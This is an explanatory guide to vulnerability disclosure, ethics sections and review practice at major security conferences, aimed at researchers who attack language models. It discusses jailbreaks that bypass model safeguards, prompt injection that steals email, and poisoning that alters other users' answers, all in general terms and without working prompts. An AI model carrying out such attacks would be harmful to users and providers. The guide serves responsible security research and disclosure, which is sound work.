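The calls for papers from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) describe no embargo for papers. The organizers let authors delay the release of artifacts such as exploits, but the paper may already explain the attack before the artifacts are released.

Authors cannot count on withdrawing a paper to gain time. NDSS and S&P forbid withdrawal once reviews have gone out, which is 25 September for NDSS's fall cycle. If a vendor asks for more time after the reviews are out, the authors can only raise the problem with the chairs. At USENIX, the chairs may approve a withdrawal request.

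### Where the 45-day and 90-day windows come from

The 45-day window comes from the coordinating body CERT/CC, which announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had a fix (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the rule but allows earlier or later publication in some circumstances, such as active exploitation, unusually serious or trivial threats, and flaws that require changes to an established standard. In its guidance for vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them, so a vendor does not gain time by ignoring the message.

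Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day window well known in the 2010s. The Open Source Security Foundation's template, the *Model Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, sets a 90-day maximum. If a project's maintainers respond within 21 days, the finder normally publishes 90 days after notifying them, or sooner if they release a fix.

CERT/CC chose its window two decades before commercial chatbots, and OpenSSF wrote its template for software maintainers. Unlike installed software, a hosted model can be changed for all users at once by the company that runs it. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one business day, which suggests that 90 days is generous for some flaws. The OpenSSF provision for publishing once a fix is out suits those flaws well. A jailbreak that exploits what a model learned in training may take longer to address, because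 the developer may need to retrain the model or a filter and then check that the change does not cause refusals of harmless requests.

In all three cycles above, authors who notify the vendor by submission day leave at least 140 days before the camera-ready deadline, enough for either a 45-day or a 90-day window. The length of the window matters more when authors notify late or want to post a preprint.

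For open-weight models, neither number has an obvious basis, because downloaded copies stay unpatched however long the authors wait. It makes more sense to agree on a short window with the companies that host the model, long enough for them to add filters. If publishing the full method would still be dangerous after that, a longer window won't solve the problem, and the authors must decide whether to withhold some details.

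When several vendors share a flaw, the authors need one publication date for all of them. If they notify one company on 25 August and discover on 15 September that a second is affected, the second company's 90 days run until 14 December. Publishing as soon as the first company has a fix would expose the second company's users. CERT/CC tells affected vendors when it plans to publish and negotiates other dates where necessary. Its exception for flaws in an established standard is the closest match to a weakness in a whole class of models, although no single body can change a class of models the way a standards body can change a standard.

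Authors who go through CERT/CC should agree with it on the publication timing at the start. If the team in the USENIX example had reported the flaw to CERT/CC on submission day, CERT/CC would normally have published it around 9 October, almost a month before the rebuttal. CERT/CC also credits whoever reported the flaw unless they ask it not to, so the notice could reveal the authors' names to reviewers.

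### Preprints and proof of notification

A preprint that describes the attack ends the disclosure window, just as the conference paper does. In the USENIX example, authors who want to post one during review should wait until 23 November unless the developer agrees to an earlier date. If they wait ten more days, they also avoid publicity while the committee is deciding.

The conferences differ on publicity. USENIX lets authors disclose flaws to vendors and the public during review, but asks them not to time announcements in a way that reveals their identity to reviewers. NDSS discourages but allows preprints, and prohibits wide advertising under penalty of desk rejection. S&P authors should also avoid wide advertising, but can ask the chairs for an exception in special circumstances. A flaw that puts many users at risk would be a good reason to ask, since a public warning may protect them.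 For 2027, S&P authors who present their work elsewhere should not mention where they have submitted it.

Authors also have to show that they notified the vendor without revealing their identities to reviewers. A submission can give the date of the report, the type of channel used and a summary of the reply, and leave out names, case numbers and links to the vendor's public acknowledgments. Vendors often credit researchers when they announce a fix, so authors should ask the vendor to delay the credit until the conference has decided on the paper.

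None of the three calls describes a way to verify a notification. Reviewers who doubt the authors' account could ask the chairs to look at the correspondence. USENIX already has a similar arrangement for citations that would identify the authors. Authors blind these citations in the paper and email the full versions to the chairs. They could probably send vendor emails the same way, but they should ask first.

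The S&P ban on full CVE identifiers addresses the same problem. The public notice about CVE-2026-23836, a flaw in the submission system HotCRP, names the two researchers who reported it and their laboratory. Anyone who found that number in an anonymous paper could identify the probable authors with one search. The word "full" suggests that authors may give part of an identifier, though a description of the flaw and the date of the report would be safer. Authors can add the full identifier to the camera-ready version.

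### Models that change during review

A hosted model may change several times between submission and publication, and the authors' report to the vendor may cause one of the changes. The attack may no longer work when a reviewer or reader tries it. Authors therefore need to record the exact model version and date of every test, and to keep the outputs that support their results.

USENIX freezes artifacts three days after the submission deadline, and S&P freezes them at the deadline. A test of the vendor's updated model may also count as new material in an S&P rebuttal, so the camera-ready version is the natural place to report the results. If the attack still works on the updated model, the authors should tell the vendor again, because it may believe the update solved the problem. If the attack fails, they should be careful about claiming a fix, since an unrelated change could have broken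 their particular prompts without removing the weakness.

### The HotCRP breach

The breach of HotCRP in January 2026 is the strongest practical argument against submitting a paper before notifying the vendor. Security Delta's *Apply now for ACM CCS 2026* gives 14 January as the deadline for the conference's first cycle. Kohler (2026), who signed *Security notice 202601* for HotCRP, writes that on 16 January an attacker exploited a flaw in the system to download other authors' submissions, taking the PDFs and attachments of about 500 papers. The ACM CCS chairs report about 500 PDF files and attachments, which could mean fewer papers.

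The flaw allowed any author to download documents from other submissions, but not to choose which ones, so an intruder looking for an attack on one company's model would have needed luck or many downloads. Kohler found no evidence of bulk downloads from other conferences. He fixed the flaw, along with a separate critical one that could have let an attacker run code remotely, which researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, had reported the same day. NVD's *CVE-2026-25156 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a third weakness, through which a malicious upload could act with the HotCRP access of whoever opened it.

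The chairs contacted the affected authors on the day of the breach. They kept a timestamped copy of the stolen material and invited authors to come forward if they believed someone had taken their ideas. These steps help authors prove that they had an idea first, but they don't help a vendor whose product has an unreported flaw described in one of the files. The chairs and Kohler announced no plan to warn such vendors, so the authors had to do it.

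Authors who had not yet notified the vendor should have done so that day and mentioned the breach. They could no longer assume that only they and the reviewers knew about the flaw, which weakens any argument for delay. A stolen manuscript does not prove that anyone is exploiting the flaw, though, and neither notice reports such a case.

Attack code may also be at risk. USENIX authors must put links to their artifacts in the paper, so anyone who steals the PDF also gets the links. S&P authors must have a draft in the system 24 hours before the deadline, so a description of the flaw may be on the server before the paper is finished.

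Submitting a paper does not count as notifying the vendor, even if a reviewer works there. The S&P committee for 2027 includes researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, but committee members are not allowed to share submissions with their employers. A reviewer could learn of a serious flaw in their own company's model and be unable to report it. Authors who notify the vendor before uploading the paper avoid putting a reviewer in that position, and the vendor can already be working on the flaw if the manuscript leaks.

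## Writing the ethics section and deciding what to release

Authors who have notified the vendor still have to convince reviewers that both the experiments and the publication of the attack are acceptable. Reviewers did not watch the experiments, so they depend on what the authors write. One researcher interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) said that a reviewer cannot determine whether research was done ethically, only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up".

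### What papers reported in 2024

The same study is the fullest account of what authors used to write about ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, the last year before USENIX made ethics sections compulsory. Three coders classified the first 30 papers together. Two of them then coded independently, meeting after every 30 papers to settle doubtful cases. From the 460th paper on, one coder classified each paper, and the lead author rechecked a random 10% of the whole set.

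In a review of 1,154 papers, 839 (73 per cent) did not discuss ethics. Most of those 839 presented theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods, and reported no specific vulnerability. Another 270 papers had a separate ethics section, and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere in the text.

| Conference (2024) | Papers | Any discussion of ethics | Mention of vulnerability disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
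| USENIX Security | 416 | 143 (34%) | 118 (28%) |
| IEEE S&P | 269 | 75 (28%) | 54 (20%) |
| NDSS | 140 | 29 (21%) | 33 (24%) |
| ACM CCS | 329 | 68 (21%) | 52 (16%) |
| All four | 1,154 | 315 (27%) | 257 (22%) |

At NDSS, more papers mentioned disclosure than discussed ethics, so at least a few authors must have treated notifying the vendor as routine rather than ethical. The tables don't show how many papers described a vulnerability without mentioning disclosure, so the 257 can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. The tables also don't separate papers by subject, so it is unknown whether authors who attack machine learning models report more or less than others. None of the 24 researchers interviewed for the study gave machine learning as their field.

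The clearest difference was that papers with human subjects discussed ethics far more often (102 of 116) than other papers did (213 of 1,038). Authors who discussed ethics mostly weighed harms against benefits (159 papers) or described how they kept data confidential (110). Only 18 papers considered fairness. Several researchers said in interviews that they had dropped ideas because they could find no acceptable way to test them, which suggests that researchers think about ethics more than they write about it.

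### Stakeholder analysis and the Menlo Report

USENIX's rules for 2026, which later calls still cite, contain the most detailed instructions for an ethics section. USENIX asked for a stakeholder analysis of up to one page, or a justified alternative. Authors had to:

- identify everyone the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself;
- describe how the experiments and the publication could each affect them;
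- list the safeguards, and the harms that remained in spite of them;
- explain why they decided to do the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

Harm includes the violation of a right, even if nobody suffers a tangible loss. One of USENIX's examples is studying data that people expected to stay private.

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* helps with the first of these tasks. It divides 13 types of stakeholder into direct ones, who take part in the research or run the systems under study, and indirect ones, whom the research may affect. Its four worked examples cover network software, program verification, software signing and vulnerable code libraries, so authors who attack a model have to adapt them. They need not spend long on the division between direct and indirect, since the guide itself lists attackers as indirect in its general table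 but as direct in some of the examples.

The analysis is based on the principles in *The Menlo Report* (2012), which Dittrich and Kenneally wrote with a working group supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. The report adapts three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to biomedical and behavioural research, and adds one on law and the public interest. The right-hand column below applies all four to attacks on models.

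| Principle | What it asks of researchers | Questions for an attack on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Obtain informed consent; respect people who are affected without being the target | Did the people who read the outputs agree to it? Whose data might the model reveal? |
| Beneficence | Do no harm; assess risks and benefits systematically | Would a smaller test support the same claim? Who could misuse the method? |
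| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | Do poorly paid annotators carry the risk while others get the benefit? |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law; be transparent and accountable | Do the experiments break the terms of service? What can readers verify? |

The principles can conflict. Suppose that an extraction attack makes a model print a stranger's telephone number. If only consequences matter, the experiment may look justified, because the team deletes the number and the vendor repairs a leak that exposed thousands of people. A reader who gives priority to individual rights may object that the stranger never agreed to any of it. USENIX left the choice between these views to authors, but wanted them to explain which they followed and to state their assumptions, such as how likely misuse is.

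*The Menlo Report* also suggests that when asking every user for consent is impractical, a platform's owner may be able to consent on its customers' behalf. A model developer's written permission for a test would therefore strengthen an ethics section as well as protect the team legally.

Researchers have criticized the report as too abstract to settle hard cases. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that the Department of Homeland Security has archived it without replacing it. Only 36 of the 1,154 papers named it. Authors can best use it to check whether they have overlooked anyone.

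### Why a review board's approval does not settle the matter

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve government-funded research on human subjects. Federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom researchers obtain data through intervention or interaction, or obtain identifiable private information. A team that only sends prompts to a chatbot may do neither. The board can then correctly decide that it has nothing to review, but the program committee can't use that decision to judge whether the attack is safe to publish.

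The "Hypocrite Commits" case showed how much the two judgments can differ. During peer review, the researchers followed advice to contact their review board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The kernel developers disagreed. *The Menlo Report* had already proposed the broader test of whether research could harm people, whatever their role in it.

ACM CCS calls board approval "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient". USENIX does not expect boards to understand security research or the norms of the field. In its 2025 guidelines, it still encouraged authors to consult a board if their work might do harm, and to report the board's recommendations in the paper.

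Ethics boards can be useful to a team that attacks models, especially if it hires people to rate harmful outputs or expects to see personal data. Some researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that their boards had raised points they had missed, though one described waiting about three months for an answer. Others, particularly in industry and outside the United States, had no board to ask. Authors without a board should say so if the work involves people. The German research centre CISPA has set up a board that also reviews projects without human participants and weighs their risks against their benefits to society, though researchers there remain responsible for their own work.

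### From the experiments to the reason for publishing

Testing a commercial model uses the provider's computers, and unusual prompts may take up its safety staff's time. USENIX asks authors to consider both, along with the risk of corrupting the system or disturbing other users, and to explain why the test was necessary. The fact that an earlier study ran a similar test is not enough by itself, because the field may learn little from repeating it.

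Researchers who measure the internet have long faced similar questions. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) interviewed 16 members of a European research group, who limit harm by testing in a laboratory first, capping their request rate and giving affected people a way to contact them. All three practices also apply to research on models. A few hundred prompts are unlikely to burden a large provider, so the acceptability of a jailbreak study will seldom depend on load. Planting text where a live product might retrieve it is much riskier, because other customers could receive the altered answers.

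Someone also has to read the model's outputs. A successful jailbreak may produce threats, abuse or descriptions of violence, and a study that measures success rates may produce thousands of them. USENIX asks teams to describe how they protected their members and to show that the most junior could decide for themselves whether to take part. A doctoral student may find it hard to refuse a task from a supervisor, so a general offer to let people stop at any time is weak protection. Teams can limit exposure by having a classifier sort the outputs first and people check only a sample. They should warn any hired annotators about the content before they start and pay them for completed work even if they stop early.

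Outputs may also contain personal data, even if the team was not looking for it. The people concerned cannot consent in advance, because nobody knows whose data will appear. Authors should decide before the experiments how to store such outputs, who may see them and when to delete them. They also need to check the logs they plan to share, since a name removed from the paper may remain in a data file.

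The harm from publication comes mainly from people who reuse the attack. *The Menlo Report* warns that the details of a vulnerability can serve as a "blueprint" for malicious actors. How much harm a paper adds depends on what is already public, how much skill the attack requires, and whether a fix will reach every copy of the model. Other researchers can also cause harm if they build on a published dataset without noticing the personal data in it.

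USENIX wants authors to state which vendors they notified and what happened. The ethics section should include a refusal or an unanswered message as well as a fix. In 2025 USENIX wanted the paper to justify any violation of terms of service, but for 2026 it accepted that authors might leave out some or all of the details, as long as they had weighed the risks.

Finally, the ethics section needs to explain why the attack should be public at all. The stakeholder guide warns that ethics rules could have a "chilling effect", since criminals and hostile states face no ethics review and defenders need to know what these attackers can do. That is a good argument for studying attacks, but it does not show that a given paper has to include working prompts, or that a private report to the vendor would have achieved less. USENIX reminds authors and reviewers that the right decision is sometimes not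 to publish, and sometimes not to do the research.

That advice is easier to act on early. Amusuo, one of the guide's authors, said in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* that he, like many others, used to consider risks only when writing the paper. By then the team has sent the prompts and read the outputs. USENIX expects authors to report any unexpected harm and say what they did about it. It also considers foreseeing a harm, going ahead anyway and then advising others on how to avoid it to be unethical.

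### A weak statement and an adequate one

Suppose a team has found a general jailbreak that works on two commercial models and one open-weight model, and submits its paper to USENIX Security on 25 August 2026. A weak ethics section might read:

> This paper contains content that some readers may find offensive. Our institutional review board determined that the study did not involve human subjects. We conducted all experiments responsibly and disclosed our findings to the affected vendors. We believe our work will help the community build safer models.

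The sentences could all be true, but a reviewer could not learn from them which companies the team contacted, when, or what the companies replied. They also omit how many requests the team sent to live services, who read the outputs and what the team will release. The last sentence would fit almost any paper about an attack.

An adequate version need not be much longer than half a page:

> Our attack works on commercial models from companies A and B and on one open-weight model. It could affect people harmed by misuse of the models' answers, the companies' users and staff, anyone named in the outputs, and the three authors who read them. We developed it on the open-weight model on our own machines, but that could not show whether the companies' filters would stop it, so we sent 600 requests to each service over six days. We noticed no disruption but may have taken up safety staff's time.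 Both companies' terms forbid bypassing safeguards, so we took legal advice and accepted that we might lose our accounts. A classifier scored all outputs and three authors checked 200 of them. Each could refuse a topic without giving a reason, and one chose not to read violent material. Two outputs contained a private person's telephone number, which we deleted. We notified A and B on 3 August 2026 and offered to wait 90 days before publishing. A reproduced the attack on 10 August and is testing a filter. B has sent only an automatic reply, so we wrote to a second address on 17 August. We also told the developer of the open-weight model, which cannot repair downloaded copies. Publication may help people misuse those copies, and we cannot prevent this. We want to publish because developers of other models can test for the weakness only if they understand it, and because the defence we propose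 stopped 85 per cent of our attempts. We will release the method and the defence, but not the working prompts or the harmful outputs.

A reviewer may still disagree, because the defence lets 15 per cent of attempts through and the authors do not say what they will do if company B still has not replied when the window closes on 1 November. These are specific objections that the authors can answer in the rebuttal.

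Authors can also copy the weak statement from paper to paper. Several people interviewed by Hantke and colleagues worried that it is easy to leave to a language model. Interviewees also raised compulsory sections as a way to make authors more aware of ethics, so the community has not settled whether the requirement does more good than harm. In the study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues, one researcher who described writing some of the field's early ethics sections opposed requiring them of everybody because boilerplate lowers the value of the other sections.

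Using a language model to word the ethics section is a smaller problem than using it to supply the reasoning. The stakeholder guide's authors, for example, acknowledge that ChatGPT wrote much of the first draft from their outline and that they revised it. ACM CCS allows such use but requires authors who generate substantial text to name the tool, identify the passages and explain how they checked them. A model that has not been given the team's records may invent the number of requests the team sent and the vendor's reply.

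### When open science rules conflict with safety

The conferences ask authors to share their artifacts so that other researchers can check the results. For a paper about an attack, the artifacts may include the attack itself. ACM CCS requires an appendix listing every artifact needed to evaluate the paper and how reviewers can get it. If a central claim depends on something the authors have withheld without a convincing reason, the committee may reject the paper.

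In its 2026 call for papers, USENIX accepts explained exceptions to artifact sharing, for instance to keep attackers from using a method before defences are in place. In its instructions for accepted papers, it also asks authors to explain why an artifact will not be available. The strictest wording is in USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, a page for authors whose artifacts undergo evaluation. Under that policy, failure to share them publicly and permanently leads to "immediate rejection", even after conditional acceptance. This threat is probably aimed at authors who promise to share and then don't. CCS has a similar exception for attacks whose early release would be dangerous, and suggests partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts as a substitute.

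Authors should settle what they will release before they submit. For 2026, USENIX made acceptance conditional on any artifact provided at submission remaining publicly available. The team in the example could therefore commit itself to publishing its working prompts by giving them to reviewers. It should ask the chairs beforehand whether reviewers may see the prompts in confidence. CCS limits access to the assigned reviewers and treats unauthorized sharing as a serious ethical violation, but confidentiality rules would not have stopped the HotCRP intruders. A password that the chairs pass on separately would be safer than one printed in the PDF.

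There are five main options, and authors can choose a different one for each artifact:

| Option | Where it fits | Cost to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The vendor has fixed the flaw, or the material adds little to what is public | None at first, though a hosted model may change |
| Release after a fix | A vendor is working on a hosted model | Outsiders must wait, and may then be unable to test the vulnerable version |
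| Access on request | Other researchers need material that is unsafe to post | Depends on whom the authors trust and whether they keep answering |
| Redaction | Harmful or personal details are not essential to the claim | Readers can check the method but perhaps not the exact success rate |
| Withholding | Misuse could be severe and no fix will reach all copies | Readers have to take the result on trust |

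Releasing the material after a fix is attractive for commercial models. But once the developer has changed the model and retired the old version, readers can use the prompts to check that the fix works but not to confirm that the attack did. Authors can preserve some evidence by publishing redacted outputs with dates and model versions. With open-weight models, anyone can repeat the experiment on the same parameters years later, including people who want to misuse it.

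Access on request keeps the material from casual misuse, but someone has to judge the applicants. A known professor will probably get an answer sooner than a student at a university the authors have never heard of. Access may also end when the person handling requests changes jobs. A university archive or another institution with written criteria would be more reliable, if one is willing to do it.

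Redacting dangerous material often removes less useful information than other ways of limiting a release. A team can share its code with harmless test questions that the model also refuses, so that others can see how the method works without receiving dangerous instructions. However, the model's safeguards may differ between harmless and dangerous topics, so the attack's success rate on harmless questions may not hold for dangerous ones.

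Withholding artifacts achieves little if the paper explains the attack in full. A competent programmer can rebuild simple code from a clear description, so withholding it may mainly delay less skilled attackers and create extra work for honest researchers. Authors who consider an attack too dangerous to release also need to check how much the paper's text reveals. If they remove the essential step from both the artifacts and the text, reviewers may reasonably ask whether the paper still contributes enough to publish.

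## How reviewers judge ethics and when papers are rejected

The same reviewers judge whether an attack is new, correct and ethical, and most have no formal ethics training. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, of whom only seven had received any, for instance through a university course or an ethics board.

Their study is also the main source on what happens to a paper after a reviewer has doubts. Besides the 99 calls for papers, the group analysed 12 messages from USENIX program chairs and 37 review form templates. The templates go back to 2019, but those from IEEE S&P only to 2025. The interviews took place between April 2025 and January 2026, and five interviewees listed machine learning security among their fields. People who agree to talk about research ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The sample also excludes anyone whose work the four conferences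 never published, including people whose papers they may have rejected on ethical grounds.

### From a reviewer's flag to the chairs' decision

In the previous section's example, a team has a jailbreak that works on two commercial models and one open-weight model. A reviewer at USENIX Security notices that company B has sent only an automatic reply, and wonders what the authors will do if it sends nothing more. The reviewer flags the paper in the review form and explains the concern. One or two members of the research ethics committee then read the paper, assess how the authors dealt with the problem and send them questions through HotCRP.

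The team offered to wait until 1 November. The rebuttal opens on 5 November, so the team can then report whether company B ever answered and whether the team asked CERT/CC for help. The committee members weigh the reply and make a recommendation, but the program chairs decide whether to reject the paper. Committee chairs described this sequence to Hantke and colleagues as typical, so the details may vary between conferences and years.

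The procedure starts only if somebody flags the paper. Interviewees worried that reviewers who focus on the technical content overlook ethical problems, and one suggested that the committee also check a random sample of unflagged papers. Reviewers are unlikely to miss the risk in a jailbreak that produces weapons advice, but they could more easily miss personal data in a log file that the authors plan to release.

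Hantke and colleagues also asked what a review form should contain. On a scale from one to five, interviewees gave 4.55 to a free-text field where reviewers explain their concerns to the committee, but only 2.55 to a numerical ethics score. One program chair wanted a field hidden from authors, since reviewers are sometimes unsure whether they have found a violation. Reviewers often flag missing information about coordinated disclosure, which authors can prevent by including the disclosure dates and the replies they received.

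Chairs have tended to pick committee members informally from people who had already worked on the ethics of some papers. In 2025 USENIX brought in philosophers and paired each with a technical member, which two interviewees mentioned as an example to follow. The pairing makes sense for papers that attack models, because a philosopher may ask whether the people named in a model's outputs have been wronged, and a security researcher can tell whether a proposed filter would stop the attack.

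Authors can seldom get an ethics ruling before they start a study. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult the ethics committee about research ideas, but at least four senior ones thought its members would not have the time. According to two senior researchers, there was once a service for such questions, but it closed because few people used it. The committee therefore usually first sees a study after the team has finished the experiments.

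Conflict-of-interest rules mostly concern ties between reviewers and authors, such as a shared employer or a recent joint paper. A reviewer who works for a company whose product the paper attacks may have no such tie and still prefer that the paper not appear. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires both committee members and authors to declare competing interests related to the work. Authors can also describe an unusual conflict in the submission form for the chairs to review, but must do so by the registration deadline.

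### Ethics decisions in the CCS tracks

ACM CCS runs each subject track as a small conference with its own chairs and committee, while the program chairs manage the conference as a whole. The track chairs handle ethical concerns themselves. In early 2026, Hantke and colleagues saw no sign that the organizers planned a central ethics committee for that year's conference.

So a jailbreak paper goes to chairs who know machine learning, but no group dedicated to ethics reviews it. Two tracks might also treat similar cases differently. A paper on a prompt injection that steals email through a web browser could fit either machine learning or web security, and authors must choose one track and justify the choice. The chairs may move the paper to another track, and the program chairs take over if every chair of a track has a conflict of interest.

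CCS does not explain in its call how a reviewer's ethics concern reaches the track chairs, or whether the chairs ask authors separate questions about ethics. A team should therefore assume that the four-day rebuttal is its only chance to respond.

### Four grounds for rejection

People may say a paper "failed on ethics" when the committee rejected it for a more specific reason or a different one. The reason matters because some faults are much easier to fix than others.

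| Ground | Example | Who usually decides | Can the authors repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate ethics section | A USENIX Security 2026 paper without the required appendix | Chairs, often before review | Only in a new submission |
| Poor fit with the conference | A list of prompts that worked on one chatbot | Chairs, sometimes on reviewers' advice | Only with more research |
| Undisclosed vulnerability | A prompt injection in a live product that the authors have reported to nobody | Chairs, after reviewers or the ethics committee object | Often, by notifying the vendor during review |
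| Harm already done | An experiment that gave altered answers to other customers | Chairs, after reviewers or the ethics committee object | No, though they can limit further damage |

The reason for a rejection also affects when authors can resubmit. ACM CCS barred papers rejected in the first cycle of 2026 from the second, but made an exception for papers the chairs had rejected administratively for breaking the submission rules. If such a paper had received no reviews, its authors could resubmit it on 29 April, three and a half months after the first deadline.

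The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors to wait one year from the original submission before resubmitting a rejected paper. They may resubmit in the next cycle if the paper was rejected without review for bad formatting or a breach of anonymity. That exception does not mention the compulsory ethics field, so a team that leaves the field blank risks having to wait the full year.

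### How many papers failed on the ethics section

Ethics sections were newly compulsory in the first cycle of USENIX Security 2025. Hantke and colleagues, citing the program chairs' message to attendees, write that the new rule "led to an over 20% rejection rate", mainly because sections were missing. This is the figure people are most likely to hear.

*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes a passage reporting that the conference received 2,385 submissions over two cycles and that the chairs administratively rejected 350 of them (14.7 per cent), 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. This overall rate is compatible with a first-cycle rate above 20 per cent if the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, in which case the second-cycle rate was about 9 per cent at most.

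These percentages count papers that broke any submission policy, and the quoted passage does not divide them by reason, so they could include papers that were too long or revealed their authors' names. The claim that missing ethics sections were the main cause therefore rests on Hantke and colleagues' reading of the message. Neither percentage measures how many papers described unethical research, since the chairs rejected these papers for breaking submission rules. The number of papers that committees rejected after an ethics review would be more informative, but neither source gives it.

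The fall from 245 to 105 suggests that many authors hadn't known the rule. In the list of main changes in its August 2024 call, USENIX offered an "extra page to discuss ethics considerations", which a hurried reader could think was optional. The requirement to include the discussion appeared further down. In the list on the conference website, USENIX calls the discussion "mandatory".

For 2026, USENIX set stricter rules for the format of the ethics section. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix was missing, lacked required information or had the wrong name.

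The CCS rule is harder to apply mechanically because someone has to decide that a paper raises ethical concerns before rejecting it for not discussing them. That decision is easy when the paper describes an attack on a deployed commercial model.

### Why a collection of jailbreaks can fail on fit

Machine learning papers face special rules about their subject, which a committee may apply before anyone examines the ethics. In its list of topics for 2026, USENIX told authors working on the security or privacy of machine learning to read the whole section on such papers "to prevent desk rejection". It describes the symposium as a venue for systems security, so the work must be relevant to researchers in that wider field. For 2027, USENIX (2026) still allows the chairs to reject without full review any paper that has no clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems.

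ACM CCS is more explicit and considers papers that present "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes" out of scope. Papers must also include a threat model that addresses generality, for example by showing that the attack works across several model architectures or families. CCS looks for results that other researchers can build on, such as attack patterns or a systematic account of a problem.

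Suppose a student spends a month testing one chatbot and finds 60 prompts that make it break its rules. The student sorts them by topic, reports them to the developer and writes a careful ethics section. CCS would probably still reject the paper, because it does not explain why the prompts work or show whether they would work on another model. The student should report the prompts even if no conference would publish them, since some may be dangerous.

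To fit CCS, the student would have to find the common technique behind the prompts and test it on several models. This would make the paper more useful, but the student would have more vendors to notify. A general technique is also more useful to attackers than a list of prompts that one company can block, so the rules on fit favour the papers for which disclosure matters most.

A real vulnerability does not guarantee acceptance at the other conferences either. In a blog post, *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a member of that year's program committee describes reviewing 20 papers, of which two were accepted. Many of the 20 revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities but were rejected because they read like technical write-ups. One reviewer's papers may not be typical, but they show why a rejection is weak evidence that an attack paper had an ethics problem.

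### Missing disclosure and harm already done

Most people interviewed by Hantke and colleagues saw rejection on ethical grounds as a last resort. They wanted the committee to hear from the authors first and to consider how severe and reversible the harm was. Authors can often fix missing disclosure during the review by writing to the vendor and telling the committee in the rebuttal, but they cannot undo bad treatment of participants.

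One ethics committee chair took the stricter view that authors are responsible for knowing any disclosure requirement stated explicitly in the call for papers, and that the committee may reject a paper that ignores it. This argument is strong at IEEE S&P, which requires notification by the rebuttal deadline, but weaker at USENIX Security 2027, whose call has no such requirement.

Late notification brings the paper into line with the rules, but if the authors posted the attack online before giving notice, people may already have used it. The committee would then have to consider the resulting harm as well as the late notification.

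Several interviewees wanted to allow exceptions to the usual disclosure practice, citing vendors that had broken an agreed embargo and hardware makers whose products take years to change. Authors could have similar reason to be cautious with an AI developer that has broken an embargo before. The argument about long product cycles seldom applies to hosted models.

Harm during the experiments is the most serious of the four grounds. Examples would be running a poisoning test that affected other people's answers, or keeping strangers' private data after it was no longer needed for the paper. Not every harm leads to rejection. For 2025, USENIX accepted that causing negative outcomes is sometimes a necessary and legitimate part of security research, but authors had to show how they had reduced the risks. USENIX could reject a paper whose authors had not considered the risks, regardless of its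 scientific value.

Interviewees generally thought that the committee should reject a paper based on a harmful experiment even if the result was important. One junior researcher disagreed, because publishing the paper lets many people, not only its authors, look for a defence. Hantke and colleagues add that other teams may repeat a harmful experiment if they don't know it has already been done.

Rejecting a paper can delay defences against the attack and leave the field without a warning. For attacks on commercial models, authors can avoid some of the delay by sending the result to the vendor and other affected companies, which can start on a defence without a conference paper. The lack of warning is harder to avoid, unless the authors or the chairs find another way to alert the field.

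### Inconsistency, box-ticking and the case for enforcement

One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one of the four conferences rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. Hantke and colleagues name neither the paper nor the conferences, and it is unclear whether the authors changed anything between the two submissions. If they notified a vendor or removed personal data, both decisions may have been right.

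Reviewers would still be somewhat inconsistent even if all four conferences adopted the same ethics rules, because they also disagree about scientific merit. Doupé summarizes a 2022 study in which he and colleagues interviewed 21 program committee members, 12 of them chairs. Nineteen named novelty as a criterion and nine named correctness. One chair called novelty "definitely subjective", and the researchers treat randomness in reviews as a systemic problem. Another participant said that low acceptance rates can tempt reviewers to look for reasons to reject. A vague sentence about disclosure would give those reviewers an easy reason.

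The conferences could more easily reduce the inconsistency that comes from changing rules. Half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that guidelines change every year. A senior researcher said that every program chair wants to run experiments but that the community does not evaluate enough of them. Interviewees liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four conferences, which scored 4.00 out of 5. They also doubted that it could meet four sets of deadlines, and asked who would pay for it and answer for its decisions. (The interviewers had told people to ignore feasibility when rating proposals, so the score probably overstates the support.)

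Some direct evidence supports the complaint about box-ticking. Two junior researchers admitted to reusing wording from other papers or having a language model write the ethics section. A senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complex password rules, which lead people to reuse the same password. One program chair reported that almost everyone they had spoken to hated the compulsory section, mainly because of the desk rejections. Two interviewees questioned whether the section was worth the trouble, since few past submissions had raised serious concerns.

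More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. The best argument for making these sections compulsory is that the worst problems tend to occur in papers whose authors do not realize that ethics applies to their work. Such authors would leave out an optional section. This is a good reason to ask every author about ethics, but not to reject a paper because its appendix has the wrong name. A compulsory field in the submission form, as at IEEE S&P, serves the same purpose with less risk of rejecting a sound paper over a formality.

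Rejecting unethical work is easier to justify. A former program chair argued that if committees never rejected anyone for unethical behaviour, people willing to act unethically would have no incentive to stop. Another saw rejection as a way for authors to learn what they had failed to consider. Critics reply that authors can publish elsewhere, but two interviewees largely dismissed this because papers at lesser venues do little for a researcher's career.

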